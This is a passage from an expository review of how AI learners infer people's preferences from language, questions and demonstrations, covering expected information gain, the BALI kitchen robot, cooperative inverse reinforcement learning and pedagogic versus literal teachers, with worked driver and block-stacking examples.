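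Thirty people also rated videos of the rescue and cooking agents from 1 to 5. The average rating for chopping in the right order was 4.47 with two programs and 1.70 with one. The raters judged whether an agent followed the written instruction, so the study does not show whether the instruction matched what someone wanted.

The single programs often had grounding errors. GPT-4o referred to variables that did not exist, such as a record of the last item delivered. In the household setting, its programs were supposed to penalise the agent for going near the stool on its way to the eggs. They applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down an item, so the agent had no reason to avoid the stool on the way.

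### When speakers are vague, mistaken or insincere

Each of these models can learn from a sentence only because it includes an assumption about the person who says it.

| Model | Assumption about the driver | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-rational choice | Chooses words for the routes they stand for, from a known list | The driver doesn't know that "avoid traffic" is an option |
| Informative speaker | Knows the truth and tries to convey it | The driver blames tolls out of habit |
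| Speaker with a horizon | Considers how the words will affect later trips | The driver is thinking only of today |
| Lin and colleagues' mixture | Balances requests and descriptions in a fixed proportion | The driver only ever asks for particular routes |
| Regression on feedback | Expresses stronger feelings about larger rewards | "Great, another toll" |
| *Masked IRL* | Mentions everything that matters | The driver also hates traffic but complains only about tolls |
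| Reward written by GPT-4o | Gives a correct and complete instruction | The driver forgets to mention the school |

Vague sentences do limited harm if the learner keeps track of their possible meanings. "I hate that road", said about route C, fits the toll hypothesis and the traffic hypothesis equally well, so a learner that considers both stays at 50%. The sentences do harm when the learner chooses one meaning too early, as GPT-5 sometimes did with "Stay away".

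Mistaken speakers are a greater problem, because they repeat their mistakes. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate pieces of evidence, which treats them as independent once the reward is known. On the new trip, each "avoid tolls" multiplies the odds of the toll hypothesis by 5.3, so after five repetitions the odds are about 4,200 to 1. But if the driver is wrong about what bothers them, all five sentences come from the same false belief and provide little more evidence than one.

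Actual trips can correct such a mistake, but only if they include the right new roads. Suppose a driver says "avoid tolls" once, but then takes the quiet toll road on four of five new trips. The learner's belief in the toll hypothesis falls from 84% to 3%.

Insincere speakers have a reason to say something whether or not it is true. Suppose an employer refunds tolls only to drivers who complain about them. Drivers who hate traffic may then complain about tolls as often as drivers who hate tolls, so a complaint carries no information about which kind of driver made it. A learner that still uses the earlier figures of 90% and 20% would raise its belief that the driver hates tolls to 82%. The experiments above give little evidence about this problem, because the people in them were asked or paid to help the listener.

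A learner that grounds an honest, accurate sentence wrongly can take it to mean the opposite. If the learner's map shows the toll on the wrong road of the new trip, it interprets "avoid tolls" as a request for the road that actually has the toll. It then compares that road's true features under the two hypotheses, and its belief in the toll hypothesis falls to 16% instead of rising to 84%.

Language models reduce the need for hand-made groundings, but researchers disagree about how well they understand what speakers leave unsaid. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) cites some studies that found pragmatic abilities in language models and others that found significant gaps. *PragReST* (2026) also describes inferring unstated meaning as a continuing difficulty, and trains models to consider what else a speaker could have said. The studies these papers cite date from 2023 to 2025, so newer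 models may do better. A model that understood every sentence would still need evidence about whether the driver was right.

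## Questions, answers and people who teach

In the models so far, the driver decides what to say and when. A passenger who wondered whether the driver minded tolls or traffic could ask. MaxEnt IRL cannot ask, because it takes a fixed set of demonstrations and returns one set of weights. On the old roads, it returns −0.417 for toll miles and −0.417 for busy miles. It would return the same pair for a driver whose trips on many different roads showed an equal dislike of both, so a reader cannot tell from the weights whether an estimate is well supported or arbitrary.

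The log-likelihood stays flat when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, so a designer could use it to find out that the demonstrations don't determine the two weights separately. But the method has no step that looks for flat directions and no action that would gather the missing evidence, and a learner that asks questions needs both.

### What an answer is worth

The usual way to record doubt is to replace the single estimate with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible reward. The probabilities of the toll and traffic hypotheses form one such belief.

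Jeon and colleagues use such a belief to choose what to ask. For each question, the learner computes the expected information gain before it hears the answer:

I = Σ b(r) P(c | r) log₂ (P(c | r) / P(c))

The sum runs over all rewards r and answers c. The learner's current belief in r is b(r). P(c | r) is the probability of answer c if r is the true reward, and P(c) is the overall probability of c. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

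Suppose the learner asks "Tolls or traffic?" and the driver gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Each answer has an overall probability of 0.5. A correct answer contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.76, and a wrong one contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or −0.23. The question gives the learner 0.53 bits of information on average. The table compares this with other evidence.

| Evidence | Expected information (bits) |
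|---|---|
| An answer that is always right | 1 |
| An answer that is wrong one time in ten | 0.53 |
| An answer from a driver who blames tolls 90% of the time if they hate tolls and 20% if they hate traffic | 0.40 |
| One choice between a quiet toll road and a busy free road | 0.37 |
| Another trip on the old roads | 0 |

A fairly unreliable answer is thus worth slightly more than a trip on the most informative roads, and the driver can answer without driving anywhere. These figures depend on error rates that the designer must supply.

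The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how much the answer helps the driver. Suppose an assistant has to choose between 2 quiet toll miles and 2 busy free miles. The wrong choice lowers the driver's reward by 1.668, so an assistant that guesses loses 0.834 on average. A reliable answer reduces that loss to zero, and an answer that is wrong one time in ten reduces it to 0.167. On the old roads, the same answers still carry 1 bit and 0.53 bits, but they gain the driver nothing because route A is best under both hypotheses. Jeon and colleagues mention that a learner can account for the person's time. Such a learner would skip questions that can't change the choice of route if it also counted how much the answer would help.

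### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues also compared requesting a demonstration with requesting a choice between two trajectories. They used eight grids of 25 by 25 squares, four for learning and four for testing. Three weights determined how the reward depended on each square's colour. The learner could make up to ten requests, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 different true rewards.

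Requesting demonstrations worked better early on, when the learner had little information, and requesting comparisons worked better later. A learner that could request either narrowed the set of possible rewards further, and lost less reward on the test grids, than one that could request only demonstrations. It also reached this result in fewer steps than a learner that used only comparisons.

A demonstration is a choice among all trajectories, so it can rule out many rewards at once. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it can give at most 1 bit, but the learner can pick the two trajectories to distinguish between the rewards that remain. Jeon and colleagues point out that two earlier projects, one on robot motion and one on Atari games, had also used demonstrations first and then comparisons, an order their designers chose by hand.

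The simulated people in this experiment never made mistakes, and each answer eliminated every reward inconsistent with it. The learner also scored a comparison by its worst possible answer but a demonstration by its average result. This difference favours demonstrations, so the best moment to switch from demonstrations to comparisons may come earlier than the experiment suggests.

### A robot that names what it doubts

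A learner has to notice that it is unsure about a feature before it can ask about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu consider a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes stays farther away. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have paid too little attention to it.

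To describe this, the researchers give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁f₁(τ) + β₂θ₂f₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖfₖ(τ))

Here βᵢ is the attention the person gives to feature i. As with a single β, demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ. A product near zero could mean that the weight is near zero, so the person is indifferent to the feature, or that the attention is near zero, in which case any weight fits.

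The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations, since a feature that someone controls carefully should vary little. To estimate how much variation is normal, it compares the result with results from simulated demonstrators who either attend to that feature or ignore it. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. The robot then names the most doubtful feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

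The fitting still uses MaxEnt IRL. In the original demonstrations, β is low for the doubted feature and high for the others. In the new demonstrations, these values are swapped.

Changing β in this way could help even on the old roads. Suppose the learner asks our driver to show how to handle tolls and ignore everything else. A driver who hates tolls would still take A on 62% of trips. A driver who hates only traffic would have no reason to prefer any route, and would take A on a third of trips. Seeing route A then raises the learner's belief in the toll hypothesis from 50% to 65%. The expected information from such a trip is 0.07 bits, compared with none from an ordinary trip. But the driver has to ignore traffic completely, and telling the learner about the tolls would be easier and give much more information.

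Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave three demonstrations in each of two tasks under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it first carried out the movement it had learned so far. In the third, an experimenter read out an explanation naming the feature in doubt. They then added the new demonstrations to a fixed original set and measured how the true reward of the robot's chosen trajectories changed, on a normalised scale.

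| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 |
| Robot shows what it has learned | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative, and without it the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse. But the changes are small, and most of the benefit came from the altered values of β. When the researchers left these out, the result with explanations was −0.017. When they used them in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The researchers argue that only an explanation justifies the altered values, because it tells the learner what the person was thinking about. People's behaviour supports this. After an explanation, most said they had emphasised the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. After watching the robot move,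 they often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

The study did not test whether the robot can find the right question, because the explanation always named the correct feature. It also did not test whether a question can separate indifference from inattention, because the researchers told participants to care about all four features.

People could also misunderstand the explanation. When asked about the distance to the laptop, some showed a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as they could. Explanations did not significantly reduce the effort people reported. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred to see the robot's movement, and two preferred the plain request.

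The robot in this study uses language to ask questions, but people can answer only by moving its arm. A reply such as "I don't care about the laptop" would have no effect on the fit. Merker and colleagues suggest having the robot ask whether a feature matters before it requests any demonstrations.

### When to interrupt

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a method for a robot that takes turns with a person in a kitchen and can ask questions, which the person answers in words. The person might ask for a quick Italian dinner and put water on to boil. A language model proposes dishes that fit the person's words and actions so far, and scores how well each one fits. BALI maintains probabilities over goals, which are enough for it to decide when to ask a question. It does not use the noisy-rational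 model or fit reward weights.

The robot asks a question when its uncertainty exceeds the cost of interrupting:

H(g) > C(t) × log n

H(g) is the entropy of the robot's belief about the goal, and n is the number of plausible goals. Dividing both sides by log n gives an uncertainty between 0, when the robot is certain, and 1, when all goals are equally likely. The cost C(t) is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row.

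Suppose our learner used this rule with a threshold for asking that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over the ten trips after a question. After one complaint about tolls, its belief in the toll hypothesis is 82%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.68. If it has just asked a question, it will wait six trips before asking again. At a belief of 90%, it never asks, because the uncertainty is 0.47 and the threshold never falls below 0.5.

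The robot considers the possible answers to each question and picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. For simplicity, Ghose and colleagues treat all answers as equally likely, which can undervalue a question whose answer the robot can already predict. If a learner is 90% sure about tolls and the driver answers wrongly one time in ten, asking would reduce the entropy by 0.21 bits on average. With equal weight on both answers, the calculated entropy instead rises by 0.08 bits, because too much weight goes to the surprising answer, which would return the belief to 50%.

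The researchers tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions, with 30 recipes and an average length of about 23 steps. A mistake is an unnecessary step by the robot. The results in the table come from the version with a small language model.

| What the robot knew beforehand | Mistakes without questions | Mistakes with questions | Correct best guesses without questions | Correct best guesses with questions |
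|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the recipes | 4.90 | 4.10 | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| The list of recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| The list and many ways to make each dish | 0.12 | 0 | 68.4% | 95.0% |

When the robot did not know the recipes, it asked roughly two questions per session. With a larger language model, it made 3.12 mistakes and guessed the goal correctly 78.9% of the time. An earlier method that learns only from dialogue made 13.44 mistakes, although its best guess was right almost as often as BALI's when BALI asked no questions. Most of the reduction in mistakes therefore came from the rest of the system, which uses the person's actions and plans ahead. Questions mainly improved the robot's guesses about the goal.

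Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions and no recipe list, the robot made its last wrong guess within the first 6 to 7% of a session. That would mean at least 93% of its guesses were right, which conflicts with the accuracy figures of 75.2% and 78.9%. Those figures are the more cautious measure of the benefit.

The simulated cooks had a fixed goal and made no mistakes. Three people from the research group also tried the system with a real robot. One had asked for something healthy and was gathering vegetables when the robot asked whether the dish needed the pan or the bowl. The person answered "The bowl", and that was enough for the robot to help with a salad. The trial shows that the system can run outside a simulation, but it was too small to show how people would react to the questions or how often they would answer them badly.

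### People who know that someone is learning

A driver who knows that an assistant is watching may also drive differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone making coffee in front of a robot. Making it as efficiently as possible would teach the robot poorly. The person should explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and the robot should ask what an unfamiliar button does. The researchers note that none of this fits standard IRL, which assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there.

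One alternative is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The person and the robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on weights θ. The person knows θ, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did.

The rules contain no separate reward for teaching or learning. The person teaches because a better-informed robot increases their shared reward, and the robot learns for the same reason. Because the robot aims to serve the person's reward, seeing someone make coffee every morning doesn't give it the goal of having coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two can play optimally if their actions depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, a belief that MaxEnt IRL does not keep.

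In their main example, the person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that expects people to act this way concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

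| Person makes | Robot makes | Person's items | Robot's items | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 1.04 | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.04 of the reward from their own choice and gains 3.2 from the robot's. Teaching raises the total reward for every θ between about 0.446 and 0.554. The problem remains under the noisy-rational model. With β = 1, a robot that sees two paperclips estimates θ at 0.65 and still makes 90 paperclips, since it would switch to 50 of each only if its estimate fell below 0.556.

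The best demonstration for a learner is therefore not always the best behaviour, even when the learner assumes that it is. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an expert that went straight to the best place with a teacher that visited several good places. The robot learned a better map of the rewards from the teacher than from the expert, which showed it little more than where the maximum was.

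A person can teach even by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking game in which the person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting wastes a turn, but picking up any ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe. A learner that assumed noisy-rational choice would treat the wait as a mistake.

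An assistance game still assumes that the person has a reward function to be learned. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this assumption is already a judgement about values. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, some questions about what a person wants have no correct numerical answer, and asking more questions will not produce one. The objection is weaker for a choice between toll roads and traffic, which most people manage to trade off, than for a machine that must weigh a whole society's values. It also depends on Berlin's view, which is influential but disputed.

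### Expecting a lesson from someone who isn't teaching

A robot can learn more from a teacher if it knows the person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They call a person who simply pursues the reward literal, and one who chooses actions to inform the robot pedagogic. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it expects.

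In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a literal robot that sees someone take the pavement lowers its probability that the grass is allowed from one half to one third, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero.

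If the person is in fact literal, the pedagogic robot can become certain of something false. The opposite mistake is milder, because a literal robot watching a pedagogic person updates its beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in every game in which person and robot share the reward. Write U(person, robot) for the average reward of a pair. Then

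U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof has one step for each inequality. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. Second, when the robot is literal, teaching is by definition at least as good as performing the task. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

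They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible rewards. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and also earned the learner's points.

As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant. The theory assumes that the robot's model of a teacher is correct, and real teachers did not follow that model closely enough. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differ in how much they teach, which reduces the pedagogic robot's performance more than the literal robot's.

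Estimating how pedagogic each person was did not solve the problem. The researchers found that a model could predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions. They suggest building robots that are easier to teach rather than ones that require more from their teachers.

### Recent algorithms for assistance

Assistance games quickly become too computationally demanding to solve exactly, because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles this problem in a Minecraft building game where the person can see the structure they want but the assistant cannot. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, whereas earlier work had mostly considered only a few possible rewards.

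In tests on structures that did not appear in training, a fixed program trained to imitate human play took the place of the person. The program and the AssistanceZero assistant together completed 79.8% of the goal. The program took 158 actions, and the assistant built 27.0% of the goal. The assistant was more effective than one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that the researchers had tuned carefully. The result shows that assistance can work with an enormous number of goals, but not that people will teach such an assistant or that it would understand them if they did.

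Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look instead for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. They can make a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot starts by assigning a 20% probability to the person wanting the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape always does this, and someone who wants the tall shape does it half the time. By Bayes' theorem, that probability rises only to 33%, so an IRL robot puts its block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would also have completed the tall shape, so the person cannot get the wide shape whatever they do.

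Lazarski and Fisac overcome this limit by adding one round of reasoning about teaching. A person who wants the tall shape knows that a block on top will make the robot certain of it, while a block at the side might lead the robot to add another at the side, so they should start with the top. A robot that expects this can treat a block at the side as a signal for the wide shape, and if the person is perfectly rational, its belief in that shape rises to 100%.

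This works only if the person is quite reliable. With the paper's setting of β = 1 for the simulated robot, the belief in the wide shape reaches 71% if the person's β is 5, but only 31% if it is 1.

The researchers prove that one round gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and the person loses no reward by sending it. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of actions on each side. The office-supplies game does not meet them, because the person has to give up 0.04 of their own reward to teach. The method also does not yet cover games in which one action must signal several goals.

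The same example with the blocks shows what the robot risks if nobody is teaching. The table gives the robot's chance of building the right shape if one person in five wants the wide one and everyone is perfectly rational.

| | Person teaches | Person only performs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
| Robot expects performance | 80% | 80% |

These figures follow Milli and Dragan's ordering. Lazarski and Fisac reply to the warning by arguing that a robot which expects teaching responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. This is true of people who want the wide shape, who could never get it from the other robot. People who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side are worse off. They could avoid this by learning to start with the top, but Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in calculations,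 so we do not know how readily people would learn to do so.

An assistance game can in principle include speech, since the person's actions can include saying "It's the tolls I hate" and the robot's can include asking about tolls. But one round of reasoning about teaching does not give the sentence a meaning. The calculation starts from a person who acts as if alone and, as in MaxEnt IRL, says every sentence equally often, so the first robot learns nothing from the words. A teacher who knows this has no reason to prefer one sentence to another, so the next robot learns nothing either. With the blocks, the calculation had a small initial difference to build on, because a block at the side slightly favoured the wide shape.

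The shared reward also doesn't determine what the words mean. The driver and the assistant would do just as well if they swapped the meanings of "tolls" and "traffic", as long as both knew about the swap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this kind of coordination problem, in which several pairs of policies are equally good, and leave it for later work.

The designer therefore has to supply a link between words and rewards, as the models of informative speakers do, though a weak link can be enough. Suppose the assistant begins by assuming that drivers who hate tolls blame tolls 55% of the time, and that drivers who hate traffic blame tolls 45% of the time. When it next chooses between a quiet toll road and a busy free one, each driver has a slightly better chance of getting a good route after telling the truth. A perfectly rational teacher would then always tell the truth, and an assistant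 that expected such a teacher could rely on the answer completely.
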